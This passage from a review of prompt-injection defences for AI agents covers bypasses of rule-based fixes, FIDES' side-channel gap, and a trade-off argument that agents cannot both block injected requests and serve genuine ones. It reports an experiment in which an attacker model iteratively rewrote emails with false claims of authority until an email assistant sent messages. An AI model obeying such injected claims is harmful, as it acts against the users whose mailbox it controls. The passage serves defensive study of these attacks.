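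Radware and Zenity got past fixed rules that OpenAI and Perplexity had added, because each rule covered only one route. CaMeL and FIDES could fail in a similar way if a developer labelled data wrongly or left a tool out of the policy.

FIDES controls the data an agent sends, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent chooses, as in ZombieAgent. The FIDES designers acknowledge this gap.

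### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should help if the approval is real, but otherwise the email is an attack. An agent that can't check the claim has to treat both cases alike.

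Suppose the agent acts on such requests with probability p. It then carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to one:

Pr[attack succeeds] + Pr[genuine request blocked] = p + (1 − p) = 1

When a malicious request gives the agent exactly the same information as a genuine one, an agent that acts on 10% of these requests blocks 90% of the genuine ones. Training may make the agent more or less cautious, but it can't reduce both the share of genuine requests it blocks and the share of malicious requests it carries out.

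They also tested how easily an attacker can make a false request look genuine. The target was an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked it only to read and summarise emails. A second model, acting as the attacker, wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message, and rewrote them after each failure. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for the original emails. The best emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4. The attacker had the assistant's system prompt and up to 45 attempts per scenario, but its first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases.

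Injection filters offer little help against false claims of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard on pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, with one email in each pair falsely claiming authority. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The best reply to their argument is that developers can change what the agent can check. The proof applies only when a true and a false request look identical, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on how the agent can verify requests. The system could look for the approval in the company's own records or ask the user. It could also refuse a whole class of actions, which does little harm if users rarely need them. For example, a research agent seldom has a good reason to follow an instruction on a web page to email a stranger.

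*Kairos* (2026), which enforces rules outside the model, gives this reply some experimental support. Attacks adapted to it succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. On a set of open-ended tasks, the defended agent completed 51.7% when there was no attack, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5%. These are the developers' own results, and an 8.8% success rate is still a serious risk for an agent with mailbox access. However, they show that a defence can block most attacks without blocking most legitimate work.

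The reply is weaker for a report's conclusions. An agent can work without emailing strangers, but it needs claims from their web pages and often has no independent way to check them. Telling it to be more suspicious doesn't solve this, since verification prompting also lost some correct answers in Luo and colleagues' test.
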